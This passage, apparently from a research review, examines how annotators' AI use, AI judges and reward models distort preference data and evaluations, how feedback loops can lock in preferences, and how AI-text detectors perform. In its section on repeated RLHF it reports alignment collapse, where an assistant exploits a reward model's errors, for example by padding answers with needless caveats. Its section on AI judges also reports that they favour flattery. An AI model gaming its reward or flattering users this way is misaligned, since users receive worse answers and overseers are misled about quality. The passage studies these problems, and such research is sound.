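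No one appears to have published a measurement of how often annotators at AI companies use AI. The number of annotators dismissed for using it would not show how common it is, since a high number could result from widespread use or strict enforcement. Some OpenAI projects involve more than 10,000 contractors, so a hundred dismissals would be less than 1% of the workforce on such a project. The people caught may also have been more careless than others who used AI.

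Rates of AI use among crowd workers are a poor guide to rates among AI companies' contractors. Contractors on some OpenAI assignments reportedly earn more than 50 dollars an hour, so they have more to lose if caught using AI than someone who earns a dollar per summary. The crowd studies also measured AI use in writing, whereas clicking on the better of two answers takes less effort than asking a chatbot which one to choose. Annotators who have to check difficult answers or explain their choices in writing have more reason to use a chatbot.

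AI use also harms preference data differently from ordinary carelessness. International Business Times quotes another contractor, who has trained models for several firms and reported sometimes choosing answers at random. Random choices move the recorded preference towards 50%, so the reward model learns a weaker version of what people prefer. If annotators copy their choices from a model, the recorded preference shifts towards that model's choices, which may be the opposite of what people prefer.

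### Annotators who see a model's suggestion

Some developers and researchers show annotators a model's answer on purpose and ask them to correct it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how this affects the labels. Crowd workers tagged 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, choosing any of 20 themes that applied, such as mistrust or the influence of family and friends. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided. Others saw GPT-4's tags as a list, a list with a note that it came from AI, or highlighted options on the form.

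The majority of annotators chose only 40% of GPT-4's proposed tags without seeing them, but 81% to 87%, depending on the format, when they saw them. Telling people that the tags came from AI therefore did little to reduce the influence of the suggestions.

GPT-4 scored much higher when it was tested against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues measured this with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of a model's tags are correct with how many of the correct tags it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided annotators and 0.79 against those who had seen its suggestions. When the team repeated the test with Meta's Llama 3.1, its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

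Conclusions about the community also changed. Unaided annotators found four excerpts in which people based their decision about vaccination on data, making data the rarest personal motive. Annotators who had GPT-4's list found 19, making it tied for second most common.

The suggestions may, however, have improved the labels. The task is subjective, unaided annotators often disagreed, and GPT-4 may have pointed out themes they had overlooked. Scoring GPT-4 against annotators who had seen only Llama's suggestions would help to test this. If the suggestions mainly reminded people of themes that were really there, GPT-4 should also score much higher against these annotators than against unaided annotators. If annotators were mostly deferring, its score should rise mainly on labels that its own suggestions had influenced. In both cases, the 0.79 isn't an independent measure of GPT-4's ability.

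An employer who checked the effort, attention and confidence of the annotators who saw suggestions would have found no sign of a problem. They failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the unaided group, felt more confident, and spent longer on each excerpt, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that experts, or people who know the community, might resist suggestions better than crowd workers do.

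### How copied answers raise a test score

Suppose a model is right on 70% of the questions in a test, and that annotators write the answer key. They copy the model's answers on a random 40% of the questions and answer the rest correctly themselves. The model gets full marks on the copied questions and 70% on the others, so its reported score is

0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 70% = 82%.

If a is the model's true accuracy and s is the synthetic share of the answer key, the reported score is a + s × (1 − a). When a is 70% and s is 40%, the apparent error rate falls from 30% to 18%. This is the earlier thermometer formula, (1 − c)e, with s in place of c.

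We can work backward through the formula to estimate roughly how often Schroeder's annotators deferred to GPT-4. For their acceptance of its tags to rise from 40% to between 81% and 87%, they would have had to accept about 70% to 80% of the tags they would otherwise have rejected.

Copying does the most damage on hard questions, because annotators are more likely to ask a chatbot when they're unsure, and it may be least reliable on those questions. Suppose a model's true score is 70%, and annotators copy its answers to 40% of the test questions. If half of the copied answers are wrong, those errors are counted as correct and the reported score rises to 90%. If annotators copied an answer only after checking that it was right, the score would stay at 70%.

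The same answer key can also lead a developer to rank models in the wrong order. Suppose it contains model A's answers to 40% of the questions, and the developer uses it to test two other models. Any model's reported score is then 60% of its true accuracy plus 40% of its rate of agreement with A.

| Model | True accuracy | Agreement with A | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, whose answers the annotators copied | 70% | 100% | 82% |
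| B, a close relative of A | 70% | 90% | 78% |
| C, a better model with unrelated errors | 75% | 60% | 69% |

The 60% for C assumes yes-or-no questions, on which A and C give the same answer when both are right (52.5% of questions) or both are wrong (7.5%). C comes last even though it is the best of the three models.

If a developer trains a new model on the same labels, 12% of its training labels would be wrong (40% × 30%), and all of these would repeat A's errors. A's errors may well follow a pattern that the new model can learn, such as misreading sarcasm, whereas random mistakes largely average out. If annotators also copied from A when they wrote the test, the new model would score higher for having learned that pattern.

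### When a thousand annotators are worth twenty

Developers usually deal with unreliable annotators by hiring more of them. This works if the annotators make different mistakes. Suppose each rating has variance σ² and any two annotators' errors have correlation ρ. The sum of n ratings then has variance nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ², where the second term comes from the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of annotators. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

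(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For independent annotators, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/n. The number of independent annotators who would give an equally precise average, called the effective sample size, is therefore

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 1,000 annotators and a correlation ρ of 0.05, the effective sample size is 1,000 / 50.95, or about 20. Hiring a million annotators would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here.

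If opinion were evenly split, a developer who assumed that 1,000 annotators were independent would report a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, when the correct margin would be about 22 points.

Fairly modest AI use can produce a correlation of 0.05 between annotators' errors. Suppose each annotator has probability s of copying the same model's rating, and the model is as unreliable as a typical person. Two annotators share an error only if both copied the model, which happens with probability s², so ρ = s². The correlation therefore reaches 0.05 when 22% of annotators copy. At the 8% that Xu and Malkin found on Prolific, 1,000 annotators would be as informative as about 135 independent ones, and if a third copied, as about nine. Both numbers would be higher if annotators used different models that make different mistakes, and lower if annotators already shared biases, as people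 from similar backgrounds often do.

The formula applies to averages, and a majority vote can be more resistant to copying. If 22% of annotators copy a wrong answer and nearly everyone else is right, the right answer still wins easily. But if the others are evenly split, the copied answer gets 61% of the votes. Preference data contains many close comparisons, where two answers are about equally good and the choice is mostly a matter of taste.

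Spending the annotation budget on more questions, instead of more annotators per question, helps only with errors that vary from question to question. A model may misjudge one answer about tax law and judge the next correctly, and errors like these partly cancel out over many questions. A model's bias toward long answers recurs on every question, so adding questions does not reduce it.

Agreement among annotators can't reveal the problem either, because copying the AI increases agreement. Schroeder's five annotators unanimously accepted 8% of GPT-4's tags when they worked unaided, and 38% when the form highlighted its suggestions. Researchers normally take agreement as a sign of reliable labels, so the most heavily influenced data in the experiment would have looked the most reliable.

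### AI judges and reward models

An AI judge is the extreme case, with s equal to 1. If model A is the judge and grades answers by comparing them with its own, the true accuracies in the table no longer affect the scores. A scores 100%, the related model B scores 90%, and C, the best model, scores 60%.

AI judges can often recognise a good answer they would not have given, so their bias is usually milder than this. Lambert notes that judges tend to rate their own answers above other models', but this is hard to interpret by itself because their answers may be better. To measure favouritism, researchers need people's verdicts on the same pairs of answers. If a judge chose its own answers 65% of the time and people chose them 50% of the time, the 15-point difference would be a reasonable estimate of its favouritism. If those people had consulted the judge, however, the difference would be an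 underestimate.

In Schroeder and colleagues' data, Llama's tags scored 0.62 against GPT-4's but only 0.44 against the unaided annotators', which hints that models from different companies resemble each other more than they resemble people. This doesn't prove that the two models share errors, because crowd workers' labels are noisy, which lowers any model's score against them, and both models may have followed the theme definitions more literally than people did. If models do share errors, a panel of model judges is less useful than its size suggests. Five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent judges.

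The evidence on style is more direct. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They then compared the choices of people, four reward models and three AI judges on 100 pairs for each feature. The judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced.

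Flattery produced one of the clearest differences between people and AI judges. People chose the more flattering answer about half the time, while the AI judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. The reward models chose it about as often as people did, but they had other faults. They disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness, and they preferred the padded answer in 60% of the pairs on length. Their strongest preference was for lists, which they chose in almost 90% of pairs, but people largely shared that preference, so it's hard to call it an error.

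Bharadwaj and colleagues also report that the models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. This figure overstates the models' disagreement with the public, because each majority came from only three people. If 60% of the public prefers one answer, a panel of three will favour the other about 35% of the time, and a model that always sided with the public would contradict the panel just as often. Comparing overall rates is more reliable. With 100 pairs, the human figure of 50% for flattery has a margin of error of about 10 points, which is much too small to explain the models' 75% to 85%.

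Some of the reward models' biases may have come from their training data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers used a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. People may have chosen those answers for other reasons, such as thoroughness, and the reward models may have learned to reward the list or the jargon itself. In the rewritten pairs, which kept the rest of the answer as similar as possible, people leaned slightly against the exaggerated features (an average correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model favoured them (+0.36).

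Developers can correct part of this if they know what people prefer. Bharadwaj's team trained a reward model on additional pairs in which the exaggerated answer was marked as the worse one. The average difference between how often the model and people chose such answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, with little change on a standard benchmark for reward models. The human annotators' choices showed which features needed correcting and when to stop. If those annotators had asked an AI judge, people would have appeared to prefer flattery.

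Suppose that people are indifferent to flattery, an AI judge prefers it 80% of the time, and 40% of annotators pass their comparisons to the judge. The recorded preference for flattery is then 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 80% = 62%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, flattering answers therefore score 0.49 points higher than equally good plain ones. With β = 0.1, full optimisation would multiply the odds of a flattering answer over a plain one by about 130.

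## What happens when models and preferences shape each other

A developer who trained a model on labels that favour flattery would get a model that flatters its users more. If people who read flattering answers every day came to expect them, the next labels would favour flattery more strongly, even if every annotator worked without AI. Glickman and Sharot followed a bias from people into a classifier and back into people, but stopped after one round. A full loop takes several generations of models, so most of what researchers know about it comes from equations and simulations.

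### Selection when preferences stay fixed

Training a model repeatedly on the outputs that people choose can eliminate other kinds of output, even if people's tastes never change. Suppose an image generator shows its users several pictures at a time, and its developer trains the next version on the ones users keep. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that if the developer repeats this many times, the model moves toward the outputs with the highest reward. The reward is a score for how much people like an output.

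The effect comes from compounding. Suppose users choose among many candidates, and the chance of choosing one is proportional to e^(τr), where r is its score. One round of selection and retraining then multiplies the odds of one style over another by

e^(τΔr),

where Δr is the difference between their scores and τ, the sharpness, sets how closely people's choices follow the scores. With a lead of 0.2 and a sharpness of 1, the factor is 1.22. Ten rounds multiply the odds by 7.4, and fifty rounds by about 22,000.

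A developer who only wants popular output may be happy with this. But people who slightly prefer one style often still want to see the other sometimes, and a record of which picture won each comparison doesn't show that.

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, observed the drift toward preferred outputs in a real image model, using simulated choices. Airplanes were the most preferred of ten classes, and the model produced more of them over successive rounds. When attackers supplied some of the choices, adding a limited amount of real data was not enough to protect the model.

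### Preferences that follow the model

Wei and colleagues add the other half of the loop, in which people come to like what the model shows them. Their first rule gives the next model's output. In its simplest form, for users who choose among many candidates, it is

p_(t+1)(x) = (1 − s) × p_ref(x) + s × p_t(x) × e^(τ r_t(x)) / A_t.

A fraction 1 − s of the training data is reference data with a fixed composition p_ref. The remaining fraction s is the current model's output p_t after people select from it, which raises the share of well-liked items and lowers the share of the others. Dividing by A_t, the average of e^(τ r_t) over the model's output, makes the shares add up to 100%. When people choose between only two candidates at a time, selection follows the Bradley–Terry formula and works more slowly.

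The second rule changes the preferences:

w_(t+1) = (1 − δ) × w_t + δ × m_(t+1).

Here w_t is how much people like each feature, such as a cheerful tone, and m_(t+1) is the average of those features in the new model's output. The drift rate δ is the fraction of the way that preferences move toward that average. An item's score r_t measures how well its features match w_t.

In a simple example, two writing styles, plain and ornate, share no features, so each style's score is its preference weight. People start with a weight of 0.6 on plain and 0.4 on ornate. The model writes half of its texts in each style, the sharpness is 1, and the developer adds no reference data.

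| Round | Plain share with fixed preferences | Plain share with a drift rate of 0.5 | Weight on plain with a drift rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 65% | 63% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 73% | 73% | 0.68 |
| 7 | 80% | 86% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 88% | 98% | 0.95 |

For the first few rounds, drift slightly slows the rise of the plain style because the model's even mixture of styles pulls people toward indifference. Once the plain style has a clear lead, drift pulls people toward it.

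Drift can also change which style wins. Suppose people again prefer plain to ornate by 0.6 to 0.4, but 90% of the model's texts are ornate at the start. With fixed preferences, plain makes up about half of the texts after eleven rounds and about 98% after thirty. With a drift rate of 0.5, the first round alone raises people's weight on ornate from 0.40 to 0.64, and plain never recovers. A developer who surveyed users after ten rounds would find that they liked the ornate prose the model gave them, but could not tell from the survey that they had originally preferred plain prose.

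Wei and colleagues prove that, without reference data, any single item can end up as the only one left, with people's preferences fully matched to it. They also prove lock-in, meaning that the loop moves toward such a state from nearby ones and keeps the dominant item dominant. For two styles at a sharpness of 1, their proof applies if one style already has more than 87.5% of the output and at least 82% of the preference weight. The example in the table starts far outside that region and still ends in lock-in, so the proof doesn't cover every case of lock-in.

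Items are an exception if people can't tell them apart or if they share every feature people care about. Selection doesn't favour either one, so both can survive. For example, two equally likeable pictures of a cat may both remain long after pictures of dogs have disappeared, though either could still be lost by chance, as rare phrases are in model collapse.

### Image models with simulated users

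Wei and colleagues tested the equations on real models using CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures in ten classes. In each round, an image generator produced 10,000 pictures, and a formula standing in for the users selected 5,000 of them. The team trained the generator further on the selection, measured its new output, and updated the simulated preferences.

When the simulated users initially preferred airplanes, airplanes rose from about 10% of the pictures to over 95% within 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats became dominant instead. With 90% reference data, drawn evenly from the ten classes, the shares stayed nearly equal from both starting points. With 50% reference data, airplanes levelled off at around 50%.

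Results on text were similar but less consistent. GPT-2 was trained on news stories in four categories, and when the simulated users preferred sports, over 90% of the stories it wrote by the tenth round were about sports. But its output fluctuated from round to round, and it favored some categories over others even when all its training data was evenly mixed.

These experiments are better evidence for Ferbach's result than for the effect of changing preferences. The simulated users started out caring only about airplanes, and the drift rate was 0.01, so over 20 rounds their preferences could move at most 18% of the way toward the model's output. Wei and colleagues say that the synthetic share caused the shift in the pictures, and that preferences changed in much the same way whatever the share. A faster drift of 0.3 slowed the takeover because the users' preferences first moved toward the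 even mixture, as in the opening rounds of the table above.

The sharpness was also very high, at 5, which multiplies a preferred class's weight relative to the others by e^5, or about 148, in every round. By the first rule, airplanes would go from 10% to about 94% in one round. Trained models shifted more slowly than the formula predicts, and a second type of image generator had reached only about 59% after ten rounds.

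### How much reference data prevents lock-in

Wei and colleagues prove that with enough reference data, the model and its users always reach the same final state, wherever they start. Their condition is

s × (L_p + 2L_w) < 1,

where L_p = 2e^(2τ) × (2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ). These two numbers are upper bounds on how strongly one round can pass on a change in the model's output or in people's preferences. Even as the sharpness approaches zero, L_p is 6, so the condition needs a synthetic share below one sixth. At a sharpness of 1, it needs less than 0.3%.

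At the sharpness of 5 used in the experiments, the theorem applies only if the synthetic share is below about one ten-billionth. The stable runs had a synthetic share of 10%, roughly a billion times that limit, so the theorem doesn't explain their stability. The bounds describe the worst case, and Wei and colleagues allow for larger shares in practice.

The two-style example gives a more realistic limit. Suppose the reference data is evenly mixed, and one style has a small lead of x in both the model's output and people's preferences. Selection raises its lead in the output to about x × (1 + τ/2), and mixing in reference data multiplies that by s. The lead therefore dies out if

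s × (1 + τ/2) < 1.

| Sharpness | Highest synthetic share covered by the theorem | Actual limit for two styles |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 17% | Close to 100% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 67% |
| 5 | About one ten-billionth | 29% |

Below the limit in the last column, both styles return to 50% from any starting point. Above it, one style stays ahead, and the starting point determines which. For example, with a sharpness of 1 and a synthetic share of 80%, the leading style settles at about 81% of the output. The drift rate affects how quickly the styles settle but doesn't change the limit. The calculation suggests that the experiment's 10% was safe by a wide margin, although ten classes of pictures behave differently from two styles.

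### Choosing what the reference data contains

Collecting reference data costs money, especially for rare subjects, so Wei and colleagues propose a way to choose how much to collect and what it should contain. A developer first lists the kinds of content to protect and the minimum share each should have. The method then finds the cheapest reference data that guarantees those shares even if the selected synthetic data contains none of the protected content.

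For non-overlapping classes, this means the reference data alone must supply the minimum. If frogs are to make up 8% of the output and reference data is a third of the training set, frogs must make up 24% of the reference data. The developer repeats the calculation for different shares of synthetic data and picks the cheapest.

In the test, the team tried to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8% or more while the simulated users preferred airplanes. The team set the cost of a picture at 1 for airplanes and cars, 11 to 16 for four other classes, and 25 to 30 for the four protected classes.

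| Reference data | Synthetic share | Cost per round | Frogs | Horses | Ships | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even mixture | 50% | 41,000 | 6.7% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| Even mixture | 20% | 65,600 | 11.2% | 11.3% | 9.7% | 10.5% |
| Designed mixture | 67% | 44,043 | 8.4% | 11.3% | 8.8% | 9.2% |

The designed mixture met the target for a third less than the even mixture that also met it. This overstates the saving, because that even mixture, with a 20% synthetic share, overshot the target. Based on interpolation between the first two rows, an even mixture could probably have met the target for about 55,000, which would make the saving closer to a fifth.

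Nearly all of the designed mixture's cost comes from the protected pictures. Each training set held 5,000 pictures, and each protected class made up 8% of the set. The 400 frogs, 400 horses, 400 ships and 400 trucks together cost 44,000. The rest of the reference data is cheap pictures of cars, so raising the synthetic share from 20% to 67% lowers the mixture's cost by only about 5%.

The method worked less well on text. The goal was to keep world news at 15% of GPT-2's stories. The designed mixture achieved 14%, while an even mixture that cost a quarter less achieved 12%. A larger practical obstacle is that the developer has to name the content worth protecting in advance. That is easy for a category like frogs, but much harder for an unfashionable way of arguing that nobody has thought to list.

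### When a weak independent signal wins

Hardt reaches a much more hopeful conclusion about feedback loops in general. He assumes that people's responses always contain a part that the model does not influence, which he calls a stable signal. If f* is that signal and h is the deployed model's prediction, the average response is

α × f* + β × h,

where α is the strength of the signal and β is the strength of the model's influence.

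In his example, 10% of what determines clicks on a platform is the quality of the items and 90% is how prominently the model displays them. A model retrained on those clicks predicts

f_(t+1) = 0.1 × f* + 0.9 × f_t.

As with the mixtures of human and synthetic text discussed earlier, the error shrinks by a constant proportion each round, here a tenth, so about 10% remains after 22 rounds. The model eventually ranks items by quality, although quality accounted for only a tenth of the clicks it learned from.

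Plain retraining works here because β is below 1. If the model's influence is stronger, its predictions can grow without limit. Hardt shows that the developer can prevent this by penalizing large predictions or by rescaling all predictions after every round. The model then recovers the correct ranking of the items, but not the correct size of the differences between them.

The main calculation assumes unlimited data. With limited data, sampling error makes a weak signal harder to recover. If each round adds random error with variance v, the total variance levels off at v / (1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3v, with 90% model influence, and at about 50v with 99%. Collecting more data reduces v, but a developer needs far more of it when the model's influence is strong.

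The stable signal also includes any bias people had before AI, such as a taste for long answers, so retraining will recover that bias too.

The two theories differ mainly in whether people keep a fixed part of their own judgement. In Hardt's model, the signal f* enters the data at full strength every round, whereas in Wei's, people's original preferences fade. With a drift rate of 0.5, they make up only 0.1% of people's preferences after ten rounds, and retraining cannot recover them. The experiments on people described earlier don't settle which theory is closer to the truth. Glickman and Sharot's participants adopted only part of the classifier's bias, but the experiment was too short to show whether the rest of their judgement would have stayed independent.

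A fixed part may still not be enough if the developer retrains on selected outputs. Return to the model that starts with 90% ornate texts, and suppose that people always keep a fraction k of their original preference for plain while the rest follows the model's latest output. Ornate then has a lead in score of

0.8 × (1 − k) − 0.2 × k,

where 0.8 is its lead in the model's output and 0.2 is plain's lead in the original preferences. Plain recovers only if this is negative, which requires k to be above 80%. In Hardt's example, 10% was enough. The reason is that his model estimates each item's quality, so an overrated item loses some of its excess each round, whereas selection turns any lead in score into a growing share of the output.

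### Repeated RLHF

RLHF combines the two processes, since the reward model estimates scores and the assistant then learns to produce high-scoring answers far more often. Some developers repeat the cycle, collecting new comparisons of the latest assistant's answers and retraining the reward model on them. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show that this cycle can go wrong even if people's preferences never change. In what they call alignment collapse, the assistant finds answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining the reward model on those answers reinforces the mistake.

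For example, an assistant might learn to pad every answer with needless caveats because the reward model wrongly scores them as signs of care. Annotators would then be comparing padded answers with each other, so their choices would contain no evidence against padding. Hardt's result doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the model can change how often an item appears but never makes one disappear entirely.

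In tests on small neural networks, alignment collapse was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. Gauthier and colleagues propose training the assistant to account for how its answers will affect the next reward model. They report that language models trained this way gave better-aligned responses.

A model's biases can also spread through preference data. If its biased answers happen to be better written, annotators choose them for their quality, and the reward model learns to reward the bias as well.

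### Beliefs that people count twice

The loop can affect beliefs as well as tastes. Qiu and colleagues model a group of people trying to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes noisy measurements of it and consults an AI adviser, whose estimate is based partly on theirs. People treat the adviser as an independent source, so each person counts her evidence twice, once when she makes the measurement and again when it comes back through the adviser. This makes her more confident, and the adviser then learns from her increased confidence.

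Let λ₁ be the weight the adviser gives each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight people give the adviser's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's view as being as trustworthy as one's own. With N − 1 people and one adviser, Qiu and colleagues prove that the group settles on the truth if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ ≤ 1,

and on a false value if the product is greater than 1. In their numerical simulations, every run with a product of 0.9 moved toward the truth, and every run with 1.1 settled on a false value.

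The product of the number of people and the two weights is the factor by which old evidence grows on each trip from people to the adviser and back. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, it is 100 × 0.04 = 4. After ten trips, the earliest measurements count about a million times as much as they should. New measurements keep arriving, but they are counted normally at first, so they can't outweigh the errors in the earliest ones, and the group becomes very confident in a wrong answer.

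Qiu and colleagues call the condition for lock-in relatively weak, since with 100 people both weights only need to exceed 0.1. Whether it is weak depends on how the adviser combines people's input. If it adds up everyone's confidence, the risk of lock-in grows with the number of users. If it averages their confidence, λ₁ is 1/100, and lock-in requires λ₂ to be greater than 1, meaning that people trust the adviser more than themselves. Training a model on preferences from millions of people is probably closer to averaging, because one more annotator barely changes the result. Qiu and colleagues note that people also tend to give each member of a large group less weight.

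They also ran a simulation with written opinions, using a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, to simulate 100 people and the adviser they consulted. The simulated people started with opinions on four subjects, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, drawn from an online debating forum. In each round, the adviser summarized everyone's opinions, and the people revised their views. Another model scored each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

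The group ended up near one extreme on all four subjects, around 0.1 or 0.9. One subject was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the American Supreme Court judge, failed her own ideals by not stepping down. Opinions on this began in two camps, with an average near 0.5, and ended clustered around 0.9.

The simulation shows that the loop can produce agreement, but it is weak evidence about people. All 100 agents were copies of one model, told to trust the adviser, and they received no new facts from outside, so some convergence was likely from the start. The move to the extremes is harder to explain by the loop alone, because an adviser that faithfully summarised two equal camps would take a middle position. The model's own leanings may have decided which side won.

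### Changes in what ChatGPT users write about

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in real use by analysing WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. They extracted the ideas in the messages and arranged them in a tree, with specific ideas at the ends of the branches and broad themes near the trunk. Their main measure of diversity is high when two ideas picked at random belong to distant branches. They focused on the 2.5% of ideas most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

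Qiu and colleagues first tested whether diversity fell over time. It fell among people using GPT-4, but rose on the main measure among people using GPT-3.5. They suggest that people may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but don't think this fully explains the difference on moral and political subjects.

The second test was whether the trend in diversity turned downward when the website switched to a new version of a model. It did at all three switches, and each downturn was statistically significant on the main measure. For one switch, other measures of diversity gave unclear results. A separate analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for factors such as language and how long each person had been using the site. Diversity fell after updates on all six versions of the measure, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

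This is the closest anyone has come to observing the loop outside a laboratory, but there are other possible explanations. A new version might be better at certain tasks and attract more requests for them. Even if the updates did narrow people's ideas, the influence might run only from the model to its users. Showing a loop would require evidence that the new version was narrower because of what it had learned from earlier users. Topics are also an imperfect measure of beliefs, since two people can ask about the same election and hold opposing views on it.

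Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they don't know why diversity fell at the updates. They propose randomised trials, which AI companies could run on their own chatbots. Outside researchers could run similar trials with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users.

### Several models with different audiences

All of these loops involve a single model, but real models also learn from each other's output. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses two models that train partly on data from each other. More human selection always brings a model closer to its users' preferences if it learns only from its own output and real data, but with two models, more selection can help less or even move a model further from those preferences.

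Suppose one model generates pictures from captions and another writes captions for pictures. Users of the first model choose dramatic pictures. This selection improves the pictures at first, but the second model trains on them and starts to write dramatic captions for ordinary scenes. When the first model then trains on those captions, it gets worse at drawing what people ask for. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the pair of models settles into a stable state if both use enough real data in each round.

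Models could also diverge because they have different users. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick Grok and less likely to pick Claude. In the same experiment, 71% of participants returned to a model they had favoured earlier. If each company trains on feedback from its own users, its model may move toward their politics and attract more people like them.

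To test the training step, the team took pairs of identical open models and gave each copy simulated feedback based on real survey answers. One copy's feedback came 90% from Democrats, and the other's came 90% from Republicans. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the copies gave different answers 12%, 21% or 41% of the time, depending on the type of model. In every run, the average difference was in the expected political direction. With gentler training, the copies differed on only 3% to 4% of questions for two of the model types. A 90–10 split is much more extreme than the team expects in today's market.

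Pooling the feedback removed most of the difference between the two copies. In a single series of runs with a very small model, they disagreed on 31.9% of questions when each learned from its own audience, and on 3.8% when both learned from the whole population. The remaining disagreement is probably mostly random variation in training, since both copies then received the same kind of feedback.

If companies pooled all their feedback, their models would not drift apart politically, but the different problem that Wei and Qiu describe could get worse. Everyone would use models shaped by the same feedback loop, so if people's preferences or beliefs locked in, no separate audience would remain whose judgements could reveal it.

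## How well AI text and AI-assisted labels can be detected

Reference data protects against collapse and lock-in only if it contains no model output. A developer can be fairly sure that a web crawl from 2010 contains none, but she has to find out which of this year's web pages or this month's labels came from a model.

### How a detector scores a text

Emi and Spero (2024) describe how their company, Pangram, trains its detector. They have language models write a counterpart to each human text, on the same subject and at a similar length, so that the detector can't use topic or length to tell them apart. They then train a neural network to score the human texts near 0 and the AI counterparts near 1. Next, they run the network on many more human texts, find the ones it wrongly scores as AI, and train it again on those texts and new AI counterparts. Each time they repeat this step, false alarms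 should decrease.

Other detectors rely on how predictable a text is. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so their text is usually more predictable, or lower in perplexity, than human text. Epoch AI notes that GPTZero, another commercial detector, uses both perplexity and how much it varies across the text. Some people also write predictably, so these detectors can mistake their writing for AI text.

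Whichever method produces the score, the user has to choose a cut-off. A higher cut-off produces fewer false alarms but misses more AI text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest first choosing a tolerable rate of false alarms, then comparing how much AI text each detector misses at that rate. Researchers also use AUROC, a measure that doesn't depend on the cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

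Much of the text on the web is partly human and partly AI, and detector scores for such text are easy to misread. Pangram's newer detectors build on EditLens, a model trained on human texts and AI-edited versions of them to predict how far each edited version is from its original in meaning and wording. A score of 0.4 is therefore an estimate, made without access to the original, of how far AI moved the text from it. It doesn't mean there is a 40% chance that AI wrote the text, or that AI wrote 40% of the words.

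*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) treats EditLens scores below 0.16 as human, scores from 0.16 to 0.63 as AI-edited, and higher scores as AI-generated. On that scale, Pew's cut-off of 0.2 would fall just inside the AI-edited range. But the scores are only a rough guide to the amount of editing. In tests reported by *SnapJudge* (2026), EditLens's ranking of texts had a correlation of 0.65 with the measured degree of editing, where 1 would be a perfect match.

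A single score also doesn't show where AI edited a text. *MixDetect* (2026) measures the scope and intensity of the editing separately, then multiplies them for an overall score. Suppose AI wrote almost all of one paragraph in an article (scope 0.2, intensity 0.9) and lightly polished nearly all of another article (scope 0.9, intensity 0.2). Both articles score 0.18, but a developer could keep the human-written text in the first by deleting one paragraph.

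### Accuracy on human, AI and edited text

Leading detectors now make few mistakes when a text is entirely human or comes straight from a chatbot. Jabarian and Imas tested 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and the same number from each of four AI models. At a cut-off of 0.5, the detector Pangram flagged essentially none of the human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on the model. They also report lower error rates for some detectors, but they chose the cut-offs for those results using the test passages themselves, which makes the detectors look more accurate than they would be on new text.

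Short texts are harder to classify. On passages of under 50 words, Pangram's AUROC was at least 0.96 in every category, while GPTZero's fell as low as 0.78. Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of the short human passages as AI-generated, depending on the genre. This part of the test used only 160 human passages, so the rates for individual genres are imprecise.

Epoch AI tested detectors on text from newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and tried to make detection difficult. Each model read five passages by a well-known author and wrote a new one in the same style, then wrote another on the same topic from a prompt of a few words. The detectors caught nearly all of the passages written from short prompts but missed 10% to 18% of the imitations. They did worst on scientific writing, where Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 imitations.

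Results for edited text vary much more. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, had models polish peer reviews that scientists wrote in 2017 or earlier. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had Gemini 3 Flash reword the abstracts of published articles. The table shows the share of texts each detector classed as AI.

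| Text | Pangram | GPTZero | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages from before 2022 | 0% | 0% | Epoch AI |
| AI passages from a short prompt | 100% | 99% | Epoch AI |
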